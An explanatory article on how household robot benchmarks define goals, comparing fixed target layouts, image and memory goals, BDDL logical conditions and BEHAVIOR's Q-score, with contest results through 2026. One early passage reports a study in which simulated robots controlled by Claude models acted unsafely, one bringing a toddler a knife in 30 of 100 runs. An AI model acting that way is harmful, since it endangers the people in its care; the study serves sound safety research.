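# Goals in household robot benchmarks: fixed target states and preferences inferred from examples

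## What a household robot benchmark tests and how its goals differ

A household robot benchmark is a standard set of chores, such as setting a table, loading a dishwasher or putting away groceries, that researchers use to compare robots or the programs that control them. It also includes the rooms and objects to work on and a rule for scoring the result. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists further parts, including physical rules, recorded examples, success conditions and scoring scripts. To set the success conditions, someone has to decide what a finished chore looks like. Engineering alone cannot settle that, and two people who share a kitchen may disagree about it.

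A household robot benchmark tests an embodied agent, a program that perceives and acts through a real or simulated body. Much of the testing takes place in a simulator, which is software that draws the room as the robot's cameras would see it and calculates what happens when the robot pushes, lifts or drops something. One attempt at a task is called an episode.

Many of these agents are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. According to Kadam and Parsa (2026) in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, developers typically take a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further on robot data until it outputs motor commands, usually a short run of them at a time. Other models, such as Google's Gemini 4, control robot arms by planning the task and writing control code.

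AA-Robotics-Sim, the benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), also tests code-writing language models, which control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises for five episodes per task, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0 out of 100 but completed 61 of its 100 attempts, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The score is higher than the completion rate because it includes partial credit. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) gives a typical scheme for partial credit, which splits the goal into conditions (the mug is clean, the mug is in the coffee maker) and reports the share that hold at the end.

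*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both by asking them in text what they would do and by having them control a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The team designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so one can infer little from the rate about ordinary use. But the results do show that a model can answer well in text and still act badly when it controls a robot, so asking it what it would do is not a sufficient test.

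### Rearrangement, formally

In *Rearrangement*, Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) proposed a single task that covers most of these chores: bringing a physical environment from a starting state to a goal state.

A state gives the position and rotation, in three dimensions, of each of the room's n rigid parts (a drawer counts separately from its cabinet). The episode begins in a starting state, s₀, and succeeds if the room reaches any state in S*, the set of final states the evaluator would accept. S* is usually large, since a jar may stand anywhere on the right shelf. One convenient way to define S* is as the set of states that satisfy every predicate in a list, where a predicate is a true-or-false test such as "the cup is on the table".

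The agent never sees S*. It receives a goal specification g, which a function φ produces from the other two:

g = φ(s₀, S*)

The agent must bring the room from s₀ to some state in S*, using only g and its own observations. The evaluator has S* and checks whether the final state is in it.

Batra and colleagues limited their proposal to rigid objects and objects with rigid moving parts. They excluded folding towels and making a bed as too hard for the near term. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* has since reported that the company Figure had a humanoid do both in homes absent from its training data. The same form of definition can still cover these tasks, because a richer description of the state can include the folds in a towel.

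Benchmark designers deliberately give the agent and the evaluator different information, and current systems build this difference into their software. *EmbodiedStudio* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) presents a platform on which a coding agent writes simulated scenes and their scoring programs. In one task, the robot opens a drawer, puts a pen inside and closes it. The scoring program reads exact measurements from the simulator, while the program that moves the robot gets only the observations that the task declares. The goal can even be expressed in two languages, as in the benchmark of *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks* (2023), where the agent gets an instruction in English and the evaluator checks a logical expression, such as one stating that some object is an apple and is on top of the table.

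Evaluation is harder on a physical robot because someone or something has to measure where every object ended up, including objects hidden behind others.

How much of S* should a benchmark's designers publish? Batra and colleagues want the people who build agents to understand how scoring works, and propose a public language for scoring programs. But they advise against publishing every parameter of the tests, since working out the goal state from the specification is part of what a rearrangement agent has to do. That advice is sound only if the specification contains enough to work from, and their five ways of giving a goal differ in what they leave out:

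- A geometric goal gives coordinates for the objects that have to move, or the change in each one's position and rotation, and leaves open what may happen to any object off the list.
- An image goal is a picture of the finished scene, which leaves open the place of anything out of view, such as a plate inside a closed cupboard.
- A language goal describes the finished scene in words, as in "move the chair to the right of the sofa", and many positions usually fit the description.
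- An experience goal lets the agent explore the room in its finished condition and later asks for the same room again, without indicating which features of the room matter.
- A predicate goal hands the agent the true-or-false tests themselves, a form familiar from the household benchmark BEHAVIOR, and leaves open everything that no test mentions.

A designer can close some of these gaps by choosing a better camera angle, supplying a video, or letting the agent explore wrong versions of the room as well as the right one, so that it learns which differences matter. Whatever form g takes, Batra and colleagues propose scoring the final state by the share of tests it passes, with a zero if the agent fails a "do no harm" test on the rest of the scene.

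### Two tidy pantries

Suppose a pantry has two shelves and six items: bread, peanut butter, jam, pasta sauce, pasta and rice. Ana groups her food by meal, while Ben groups his by container, with all the jars on the upper shelf.

| | Upper shelf | Lower shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | bread, peanut butter, jam | pasta sauce, pasta, rice |
| Ben | peanut butter, jam, pasta sauce | bread, pasta, rice |

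There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide six items between two shelves, and many of them would look haphazard. Both of these pantries are tidy, and Ana and Ben disagree only about the bread and the sauce.

The instruction "tidy the pantry" is the same g for Ana and Ben, so a robot given only that instruction has to guess whose arrangement to produce. If the evaluator's S* contains only Ana's arrangement, a robot that produces Ben's fails, and better vision or a steadier gripper would not have helped it. If S* contains both arrangements, the robot passes with either, so the benchmark tests tidying in general but not whether the robot can identify what Ana wants. If the designer instead writes "bread, peanut butter and jam on the upper shelf, the rest below", the robot only has to work out how to move the food.

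Research on personalised rearrangement addresses the first case by trying to give the robot evidence about Ana. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) describes its aim as fitting one user's spatial preferences instead of a universal notion of tidiness. A preference here is what a particular person wants among outcomes that would all complete the task. Real preferences are more complicated than those in the pantry example. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026), for example, also considers when a robot should leave an object out because the person would not want it there at all.

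### Restoring a room and extending a habit

Some benchmarks give the robot coordinates and logical tests, while others give it examples of human behaviour. This difference is a poor basis for sorting benchmarks, because an example can also specify a target completely.

*Visual Room Rearrangement* (Weihs, Deitke and colleagues, 2021) builds a benchmark on the experience goal. The agent walks through a simulated room and records what it sees. The benchmark then removes the agent, moves some objects or opens and closes them, and puts the agent back to restore the room. This is hard because the agent has to remember the room and notice what has changed. The target is fixed, and the agent has already been inside the exact state that the evaluator will check. The software chose the goal positions at random, so they reflect nobody's preference and the agent has no habit to discover. Random choice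 also made it easy to produce 6,000 different rearrangements, which answers a complaint in *RoboTidy* (2025) that benchmarks with preset target positions need costly goal labels for each object.

A benchmark could run the same test in Ana's pantry by showing the robot all six items in place, emptying the shelves, and asking it to put everything back. The layout began as Ana's preference, but the robot can restore it by remembering where each item was, without knowing why the bread sits beside the jam.

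If the robot instead sees Ana's shelves before she has bought any pasta sauce, it has no example of where a new jar should go. It has to notice that the bread is with the jam, guess that Ana sorts by meal, and put the jar with the pasta. If it guessed a different habit, it could put the jar with the peanut butter. *TidyBot* (2023) automates this kind of step by using a language model to summarise a handful of a person's placements as general rules and apply them to other objects.

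Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, tested one system on both restoring a known arrangement and extending a person's preferences to new objects and scenes. They collected arrangements from 75 people in a web simulator and used those from 67 people to train NeatNet, a neural network that condenses a person's arrangements into a short list of numbers. The other eight people rated the results from 0 to 10. Some scenes held coloured shapes to sort into two lines, and people split much as Ana and Ben do, some sorting by shape and others by colour. For scenes the person had already arranged, copying that arrangement earned an average of 8.51 and NeatNet 8.76, a gap much smaller than the spread of the ratings. For a new object or scene, there was no arrangement to copy. On new scenes of coloured shapes, NeatNet averaged 9.65, while an arrangement borrowed from a randomly chosen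 other person averaged 5.88 and did well mainly when that person shared the rater's taste. Eight raters are few, but we would expect copying to do nearly as well as NeatNet when the person has already supplied the arrangement.

Raters sometimes preferred NeatNet's version of a known scene to their own, because they had placed objects a little carelessly and the network straightened them. So even a complete example is only evidence of what a person wants, though it does define the target when the task is to restore that exact arrangement, including any careless placements.

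The formula makes the dividing line exact. A specification settles the target when only one acceptable set could lie behind it. It leaves the target open when φ gives the same g for two different sets, as "tidy the pantry" does for Ana's and Ben's. Words, pictures and examples can each fall on either side:

| What the robot gets | Target settled | Target left to inference |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Bread, peanut butter and jam on the upper shelf, the rest below" | "Ana keeps together what she eats together" |
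| A picture | Ana's complete pantry, to restore | Ana's fridge, as a guide to her pantry |
| An example | A walk through the room before someone disturbs it | Ana's shelves without the sauce, then a jar of sauce |

By this measure, a photograph that hides the inside of a cupboard also leaves its target partly open. If the benchmark has a fixed target, this is a defect, and the designer would fix it by adding a second photograph. The designer of a benchmark about Ana's habits would not add a note saying where the sauce goes, because the benchmark tests whether the robot can infer that.

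*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) expresses preferences only in words. It gives the robot a task, such as putting a mug on the table, and a separate sentence about what the user likes. Some sentences state the preference outright, such as "Orient the handle outward." Others require a small inference. If a profile says the user likes to protect table surfaces, the robot has to work out that the mug belongs on a coaster. In both cases the preference limits how the robot should do the task without changing the task itself, so the benchmark scores two things. Task success measures whether the mug reached the table, and preference satisfaction measures whether it got there in the way the user wanted. For the pantry, task success would measure whether all six items are on the shelves, and preference satisfaction would measure whether they are where Ana would have put them.

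An evaluator still needs an S* to answer the second question, even though nobody has written one down for the robot. Ana can supply it by arranging all six items herself, and the benchmark can hide part of her arrangement from the robot. PARSEC, the benchmark presented in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025), gets its targets from real people in roughly this way.

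## Setting a target configuration by positions, images or a remembered room

A designer who has no particular person in mind can define the acceptable set S* by picking one finished arrangement and accepting every final state close enough to it. The designer must decide which objects count, where each one belongs, how far from that place it may be, and how to combine the results into a score.

### From a layout to a score

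Suppose a robot has to lay one place at a table with a plate, a bowl, a glass and a fork, and a vase of flowers is already there. The test covers only the four pieces of tableware. Batra and colleagues advise testing only objects directly relevant to the task, since a room contains many others. The designer records a target position for each piece and, where it matters, a target rotation.

Next, the designer needs a measure of error. The simplest is the distance from the object's centre to its target position, but this ignores rotation. A second measure adds the angle between the object's actual and target orientations. A third measures the overlap between a box around the object where it stands and another where it should stand. It divides the volume the boxes share by the total volume they cover. This ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they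 do not overlap.

A tolerance then turns the error into a pass or a fail. An IoU threshold allows larger objects a larger error. If a box slides along a side of length L, a threshold of t lets it move by

L × (1 − t) / (1 + t)

At t = 0.5 the tolerance is a third of L, or 3 cm for a mug 9 cm wide and 10 cm for a laptop 30 cm wide. Batra and colleagues argue that tolerances should suit the object, because a book may be fine anywhere on a table while a flower has to go into a narrow vase. Their first set-up in Habitat, a simulator of homes, accepted any object within 1 m of its target, so a mug meant for a table 75 cm high could have counted as correctly placed while lying on the floor underneath.

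It is tempting to combine the objects by averaging their errors. Here is how two robots might do on the table-laying task, with a tolerance of 10 cm:

| | Plate | Bowl | Glass | Fork | Average error | Share within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 cm | 3 cm | 4 cm | 300 cm | 77 cm | 75% |
| Robot B | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm | 0% |

Robot A placed three pieces properly and left the fork in another part of the room, yet Robot B has the better average despite placing nothing properly. Batra and colleagues therefore prefer the share of objects within tolerance, which they call task completion. One object far from its target cannot ruin this score, and each object can have its own tolerance. The share loses some information, since a fork 11 cm off counts the same as one 3 m off. The average is still useful as a second figure, and a 2020 table-organising contest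 that Batra and colleagues describe reported both.

Now suppose Robot A also knocks over the vase. Its score drops from 75% to 0 under the "do no harm" test that Batra and colleagues propose. The argument for the test is that a useful robot has to know what to leave alone. The test is a single true-or-false condition on the rest of the scene that the designer defines. A simple version checks that every object outside the task still overlaps sufficiently with its starting position. A more refined one might ignore objects that people don't mind having moved, or limit the forces on fragile ones.

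Setting the score to zero prevents a robot from earning points while damaging the room, but it also gives Robot A the same score as a robot that never moved. Unless the designer tunes the test, nudging a magazine lowers the score as much as smashing the vase. Reporting the share both with and without the test would show how much of a low score came from harm.

### Restoring a remembered room

The AI2-THOR rearrangement challenge, named after its simulator, uses a benchmark by Weihs and colleagues in which an agent sees a room and must later restore it from memory. In the original version, the agent has up to 250 actions to walk through the room in its target state. The software then changes between one and five objects. It moves small things such as cups and may also change how far one larger item, such as a fridge or a cabinet, stands open. *A Simple Approach for Visual Rearrangement* (2022)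 describes a version in which the agent uses colour and depth images and its own position.

Allen Institute for AI's *Rearrangement Challenge 2022* (2022) ran the task as a contest with two tracks. The two-phase track is the task just described. In the easier one-phase track, the agent gets two images from the same viewpoint at every step, one showing the room as it should be and the other as it is. The agent can compare them directly, so it hardly needs a memory.

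A movable object passes if its IoU with the target is at least 0.5. A door or drawer passes if its openness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 0.2 of the target, and a broken object always fails. Because the boxes take no account of which way up an object is, an upside-down mug can pass. Weihs and colleagues accepted this because they considered the task hard enough already. They report four figures:

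- Success is 1 if every object in the room ends within tolerance, and 0 otherwise.
- FixedStrict is the share of the initially misplaced objects that end in the right place. It drops to 0 if the agent has displaced anything that was right at the start, so it closely follows the completion score with the "do no harm" test.
- Energy remaining divides the objects' total error at the end by their total error at the start. An agent gets some credit here for carrying a cup most of the way.
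- Changed counts the objects the agent altered. Neither a high nor a low number is good in itself, but a number near zero exposes an agent that avoids mistakes by doing almost nothing.

In the first results, the best one-phase agent reached only 3.2% success and 8.9% FixedStrict on test rooms, and the best two-phase agent only 0.3% and 1.4%. Energy remaining for the two-phase agents averaged 1.10 or more, so on average they left rooms slightly further from the target than they found them. The tasks were feasible, since a hand-written program with full access to the simulator's state succeeded in 83.4% of them.

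The simulator does the fine handling, so poor motor control cannot explain these scores. If the agent is holding an object and can see the right spot within 1.5 m, the "place" action puts the object exactly there. The tolerance therefore matters less than it seems to, and the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can notice changes, remember the room and find its way around.

The "open" action gives the agent more help, because it affects only objects whose openness is wrong and sets them to the correct value. An agent can try every door and drawer it passes, fixing the wrong ones without remembering anything or risking the right ones. *SplatR* (P S, Melnik and Nandi, 2024) reports that an earlier system called TIDEE succeeded in 2.4% of two-phase episodes, and a version labelled "open-everything" in 11.7%, the highest success rate in its comparison. If that version does what its label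 suggests, much of the gain probably came from this rule of the simulator and little from better memory.

SplatR builds a three-dimensional model of the finished room from the images it collects. It can then render the room as it was from any viewpoint and compare that picture with the current camera image. It had the best FixedStrict score in the comparison, 36.35%, but succeeded in only 3.85% of episodes. P S and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that SplatR never opens or closes anything, so it fails every episode that includes a door or drawer, however many other objects it puts back. They also tested it on only 26 episodes, so 3.85% is a single success, which is compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to nearly 20%. Without the penalty for disturbing other objects, SplatR's share of fixed objects was 38.91%, so the penalty lowered its score by about two and a half points.

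A more recent one-phase score is also low. In *EnvDreamer*, Swain, Han and Torralba (2026) trained a network on 20,000 generated environments and then on the benchmark, and it scored 8.1. The same network scored 3.2 when trained on the benchmark alone. Their results table does not specify whether these figures are Success or FixedStrict, so comparing them directly with the 2021 results is unsafe. The network was deliberately simple, with colour images as its only visual input, because the aim was to compare sets of training environments, so the score is weak evidence of what the best current systems could do in these rooms.

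### Carrying an object to given coordinates

In AI Habitat's *Habitat Rearrangement Challenge 2022* (Szot, Yadav and colleagues, 2022), a simulated Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, has to move one object. The benchmark gives the object's starting and target positions as coordinates relative to the robot, so the robot doesn't have to remember a target arrangement. The rules exclude prebuilt maps and 3D models of the rooms or objects, so the robot has to use its own sensors to find out what lies between these positions.

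An episode succeeds if the robot signals that it has finished and the object's centre is within 15 cm of the target, whichever way the object is turned. This is much stricter than the 1 m allowed in the first Habitat set-up. Picking up objects is also harder, because the robot has to steer an arm until a suction gripper touches the object, whereas the agent in the earlier set-up picked things up by pointing at them. The earlier set-up, however, involved two to five objects per episode.

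The challenge does not check the positions of other objects, but an episode fails if the robot exerts more than 10 kN of force at one moment or 100 kN in total. Batra and colleagues had mentioned force as one possible part of a "do no harm" test. However, 10 kN is about the weight of a one-tonne car, so only violent collisions exceed this limit, and a robot could push a row of glasses off a counter and still succeed.

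In the easier track, where all drawers and cupboards start open, the winning team, Multi-skill mobile manipulation, succeeded in 64% of episodes. The second team succeeded in 30%, and the last of the seven teams in none. Each final score came from 1,000 episodes that the teams could not see beforehand. With that many episodes, chance could shift a score by about 3 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the winner's lead.

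These results are from 2022. The following year's challenge, AI Habitat's *NeurIPS 2023 HomeRobot* (2023), set a different task, open-vocabulary mobile manipulation, and the top team succeeded in 10% of simulated episodes. Because the tasks differ, the drop from 64% to 10% does not mean that robots got worse.

### Matching a picture of the finished room

New benchmarks still use image targets. In *Embodied Scene Rearrangement Planning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot moves furniture until a room matches a small overhead picture of it. The robot has the picture and its own camera view, but no map or exact reading of its position. The benchmark has 5,495 scenes, each with one to six pieces of furniture to move.

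Professional designers drew the target layouts, so the finished rooms look sensible. To create a starting layout, the software works backwards from the target. A simulated robot grasps each piece of furniture in turn, then moves and rotates at random until the piece stands somewhere new without touching anything. This leaves a path that the robot can retrace, whereas scattering the furniture freely might have trapped a chair behind a wardrobe that the robot could not get past. Chen and colleagues use the reversed paths as training demonstrations.

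A piece counts as placed if its outline on the floor plan has an IoU above 0.3 with the target outline. Chen and colleagues consider this loose enough to absorb small control errors and strict enough to keep the layout faithful to the picture, but it is doubtful that the threshold is strict enough. By the formula above, it allows an object to slide by just over half its length, so a sofa 2 m long could stand more than a metre from its target and pass. A sofa facing the wall instead of the room would also pass, because it covers the same rectangle.

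The best method, a planning program, completed 30.2% of the test scenes. It had the exact position of every object, so poor vision cannot explain its failures. Among the methods that worked from camera images, one that learned by trial and error completed 20.2%, and one that learned from the demonstrations completed 19.1%. A small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, completed 17.6%, which rose to 23.0% when it was replaced with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both are lightweight models well behind the current best, so these figures probably understate what a general model could now do.

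No method completed a scene with four to six pieces to move. The planner put 22% of the pieces in those scenes in place, which an all-or-nothing score would not show. Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each attempt got. In more than 60% of all attempts by the three main camera-based methods, the robot took hold of a piece but did not bring it to its target. Reaching the furniture was a much smaller problem.

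Chen and colleagues argue that one image from above conveys both which pieces of furniture to move and where to put them, while a written description becomes long and ambiguous as the number of pieces grows. A user could scan the room with a phone, drag the sofa to a new place in the resulting model, and export the picture. That is plausible for furniture, which people move rarely and like to plan, but less so for a bag of shopping, since dragging every jar to its place on a screen could take about as long as putting the jars away.

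### What a single target buys and what it costs

A simulator can score an attempt against a target layout automatically, because it tracks where every object is. It can also give every team the same episodes, so their scores can be ranked. Targets can take very little effort to create, as with AI2-THOR's random placements. Someone comparing two ways of storing a map or steering an arm needs little more than this, and asking people to judge thousands of rooms would add cost and disagreement.

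The drawback of a fixed target is that only one arrangement counts as correct, when a person might accept many. Suppose AI2-THOR's random procedure leaves a book on the kitchen worktop. An agent that moves the book to a shelf fails, though most people would call the room tidier. Failing the agent is fair only if the instruction is "put everything back as it was".

Another problem with coordinates is that no user would supply them. Nobody asks for a cup by giving its distance from the robot's gripper in metres. If other software turned a spoken request into coordinates, a benchmark like Habitat's would test only how well the robot acts on them, and its score would not reflect wrong guesses about what the user meant.

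A fixed layout can still accept many arrangements. A designer can make the tolerance as large as a whole shelf, so that books pass in any order. Batra and colleagues describe a grocery task in which seven items share one target volume. A designer can also test relative positions, such as the saucer's position on the table and the cup's position on the saucer, so that the whole setting can shift along the table. In a simple scene, an absolute test may be enough. If the cup has to end up a few millimetres above the table top and the saucer is the only thing to stand it on, a test of the cup's height shows whether the cup is on the saucer.

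*Audio-Visual Rearrangement* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) widens the set in another way. A simulated person makes a spoken request such as "I'm thirsty", and the benchmark accepts any object from a list of suitable categories. For most requests, the robot must bring the object to the person who spoke, wherever they are, and handing it to someone else does not count. The paper's baseline system succeeded in 20.5% of episodes in homes from the development set and 17.0% in new homes. Users don't have to supply coordinates, but someone still had to decide in advance which kinds of object would satisfy each request.

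Wider tolerances do not work for Ana's and Ben's pantries. Ana keeps the bread on the upper shelf and the pasta sauce on the lower one, Ben does the reverse, and they agree about the other four items. To accept both pantries with a separate test for each item, the designer has to allow the bread on either shelf and the sauce on either shelf. Four arrangements then pass, but two of them, with both items on the upper shelf or both on the lower, match neither pantry. A relative test that requires the bread and the sauce to be on different shelves rules out those two.

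But the designer could write that test only because they already knew both pantries. Suppose a third person, Cara, shelves her food alphabetically, with bread, jam and pasta on the upper shelf and pasta sauce, peanut butter and rice on the lower one. Her pantry passes the relative test but fails the benchmark, because her peanut butter is on the wrong shelf.

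## Writing the goal as logical conditions

A designer who knows both Ana's and Ben's pantries can write a goal that accepts only those two. One part of the goal lists where Ana's six items go, another lists where Ben's go, and an "or" joins them. The two mixed pantries, with the bread and the sauce on the same shelf, now fail. Cara's alphabetical pantry also fails, because the goal doesn't include her arrangement.

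The household benchmark *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines its goals as logical conditions. It introduced 100 activities and a language for defining them, the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language (BDDL). A successor, BEHAVIOR-1K, uses the same language for 1,000 activities.

### What a definition contains

A BDDL definition has three parts. The first lists the objects, each with a category from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning. The second lists facts that hold at the start, such as "the tray is on the worktop". These facts don't fix exact positions, so the simulator can build any number of different starting scenes that satisfy them. The third part is the goal.

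The smallest unit of a goal is a predicate about one object ("the sausage is cooked") or two ("the sausage is on the tray"). The writer can combine predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "if", and can apply them to categories of objects with "for all" and "exists". "For all toys, the toy is in the box" works for one toy or a hundred. "There exists a box with the toy in it" lets the robot choose the box. BDDL also has some less standard expressions for writers with no training in logic. One matches two kinds of object one to one, for goals such as giving each guest a plate.

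Here is a real definition, "serving hors d'oeuvres", in plain words:

- **Objects:** two trays, two sausages, two cherries, a worktop, an oven and a fridge.
- **Start:** the trays are on the worktop, the sausages are in the oven and the cherries are in the fridge, all in the kitchen.
- **Goal:** there is a tray with every sausage and no cherries on it, and there is a tray with every cherry and no sausages on it.

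The robot may use either tray for the sausages and may put them anywhere on it. But the goal has no condition on where the trays end up, so the robot could leave both on the floor and still pass.

The definition also leaves the robot to work out how to reach the goal. BDDL borrows its notation from PDDL, a standard language for automated planning. PDDL also describes the actions available to a planner, but BDDL describes only the room's starting and goal states.

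Logical goals still depend on tolerances, because the simulator uses measurements to determine whether a predicate holds. For "cooked", it checks the food's temperature against a threshold. Whoever programs the predicate sets that threshold, and the person who writes the goal "the sausage is cooked" may never see it.

### Choosing the chores and defining them

Srivastava and colleagues took their 100 activities from the American Time Use Survey, in which the US government records how people spend their days. They chose varied activities and left out those they could not simulate well, such as outdoor work, interacting with people or animals, and tasks with a lot of cloth or liquid.

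Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose most of the activities for the larger benchmark, *BEHAVIOR-1K*, by asking 1,461 people what they wanted robots to do for them. How people spend their time is a poor guide to this, since many people enjoy cooking or playing games. The researchers took about 2,000 activities from time-use surveys and the how-to website WikiHow, and collected fifty ratings of each on a ten-point scale. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest and recreation scored lowest. The final thousand consists of the 909 highest-scoring activities and 91 from the original BEHAVIOR.

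The survey by Li and colleagues is good evidence about which chores people want done, at least in the United States, where they ran it. They did not ask respondents how they wanted those chores to turn out, and the goals came from other people.

For the original benchmark, Srivastava and colleagues hired American freelancers through Upwork to keep their own biases out of the goals. They paid $15 per definition, or roughly $20–30 an hour. The freelancers did not need to know any logic or programming. They picked the relevant rooms and objects, then built the starting conditions and the goal by joining blocks on a screen. The software allowed only sensible combinations, so a goal could not require a cooked table, for example. At any point, a freelancer could press a button to check the draft in simulators of up to three homes, which tested whether the starting scene could be built and whether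 the goal was feasible.

This check catches goals that no robot could reach, but it doesn't test whether a household would be happy with the result. One freelancer's definition of serving snacks requires the sausages and the cherries to be kept apart, so a host who puts some of each on both trays would fail. Srivastava and colleagues accepted that people understand chores differently, so they collected two definitions of every activity, which is better than one but still few for something like tidying a bedroom.

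Non-specialists also wrote the definitions for BEHAVIOR-1K. Five people with experience in machine learning then checked a subset of each type of annotation, including the data on objects and their properties, and approved more than 96.8%, so careless mistakes are probably rare. But the checkers judged whether an annotation was reasonable, and a reasonable definition can still differ from what Ana or Ben would want.

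### Scoring an unfinished chore

BEHAVIOR's main measure is the Q-score, which gives partial credit. The difficulty with partial credit here is that a goal may have several solutions, and a robot should not earn points by doing a bit of each. The scoring software handles this in three steps:

1. It expands the goal into a list of alternative complete solutions for the objects in this particular scene. Each solution is a set of simple conditions that must all hold together.
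2. For each solution, it works out the share of conditions that hold.
3. It takes the largest share as the score.

If C₁, C₂ and so on are the solutions, then

Q = maxᵢ (number of conditions in Cᵢ that hold) / (number of conditions in Cᵢ)

Suppose there are two candles, A and B, and two baskets, and each basket must hold one candle. There are two solutions. Either A goes in basket 1 and B in basket 2, or the other way round.

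| Final state | A in 1, B in 2 | A in 2, B in 1 | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both candles on the table | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| A in basket 1, B on the table | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Both candles in basket 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| A in basket 2, B in basket 1 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

When both candles are in basket 1, two conditions hold, but they belong to different solutions, so the software cannot add them up. Each solution is half met, so Q is 0.5. Placing the second candle in basket 1 does not raise Q, which is right, since the robot will have to take one of the candles out again.

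The result depends heavily on the wording of the goal. If the goal were "for every candle, there is a basket with the candle in it", putting both candles in basket 1 would be a complete success. The two sentences sound alike, so a freelancer could easily choose the wrong one.

Partial credit also measures only how close a pantry is to the listed solutions. If Cara's pantry is scored against the goal "Ana's arrangement or Ben's", Q is 4/6, or 0.67, because four of her six items are where Ana would put them and two are where Ben would. A pantry with the bread and the sauce both on the upper shelf follows nobody's system, but it differs from Ana's by one item, so it scores 0.83, higher than Cara's tidy shelves.

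Each condition within a solution counts equally, however hard it is to meet. Some tasks seem to have only one condition, so the robot gets full credit or none. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system for the 2026 contest, which had a Q of 0.7 and a success rate of 70% for turning on a radio. For assembling gift baskets, the system averaged a Q of 0.75 in one round without completing any of its ten attempts.

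### Credit for doing nothing

Conditions that already hold at the start earn credit under the published formula. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2026 define partial success as the number of goal predicates that hold at the end of the episode divided by the total number of goal predicates, with no deduction for those that held at the beginning. Srivastava and colleagues evidently counted such conditions too. In one experiment they started the robot a few seconds before the point where a person had finished the task, and they note that Q was close to 1 from the outset.

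In the hors d'oeuvres task, a complete solution must meet eight conditions: each of the two sausages is on tray 1 and not on tray 2, and each of the two cherries is on tray 2 and not on tray 1. While the food is still in the oven and the fridge, all four "not" conditions hold, so a robot that never moves scores 0.5. A robot that puts one sausage and one cherry on each tray also scores 0.5, because two items meet both their conditions and two meet neither. Most guests would prefer this result to empty trays, but the two robots get the same score.

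The problem seems to have been small in the first BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 contest on 50 of the activities. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists four teams with a Q of 0.0000 and a fifth with 0.0019. If many goals had been partly met at the start, even a robot that accomplished nothing would have scored higher. Perhaps the chosen tasks had few conditions already met at the start, or the software left those conditions out, or these teams scored low because episodes were missing. Benchmark builders can settle this by running a robot that stands still and publishing its score with the others.

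The 2026 rules score the robot at the end of the episode, so a robot that puts a plate away and then knocks it out again loses the credit. They also record how long the robot took, how far it drove and how far its hands moved, but use these figures only to break ties. They omit the original benchmark's two measures of how much the robot disarranged the home.

### The 2025 and 2026 contests

In an early test, Srivastava and colleagues trained robots by trial and error on the 12 simplest of their activities. Under realistic conditions, Q was 0 on all 12. Most of the robots failed even when they started one second before completion.

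By the time of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which attracted 18 teams, robots could learn from recorded examples. The organisers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Past Events*. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, had a Q of 0.260 on starting scenes that the teams had not seen, and completed 12.4% of its attempts.

The second BEHAVIOR Challenge, whose results came out in November 2026, had 100 tasks in seven simulated homes, with 20,000 demonstrations lasting about 1,950 hours in total. Half of the tasks came from the previous year. The robot could use only its colour and depth images and the readings of its own body. Its time limit was one and a half times the average human time for the task, down from twice that time in 2025. The organisers ran the best submissions on 20 hidden starting scenes per task, and He and colleagues give the top six results:

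| Team | Q-score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |

A team with the same name as the winner came fourth in 2025, with a Q of 0.120. IF1001, He and colleagues' team, uses a world action model, which predicts both how the robot should move and what its cameras will see next.

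Even if the new tasks were easier, that would explain little of the improvement. On the 50 tasks from 2025, He and colleagues' system averaged a Q of 0.588 on the public starting scenes, against 0.261 for the 2025 winner, despite having less time. On 60 tasks where they compared two ways of timing the robot's movements, successful runs with the faster one averaged 211 seconds, while people steering the robot by remote control had needed 313.

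Small differences in the table mean little. He and colleagues ran their system three times on the public scenes and got Q-scores between 0.605 and 0.619, so the 0.003 gap between fourth and fifth place could easily be luck. The winner's lead is much larger than that.

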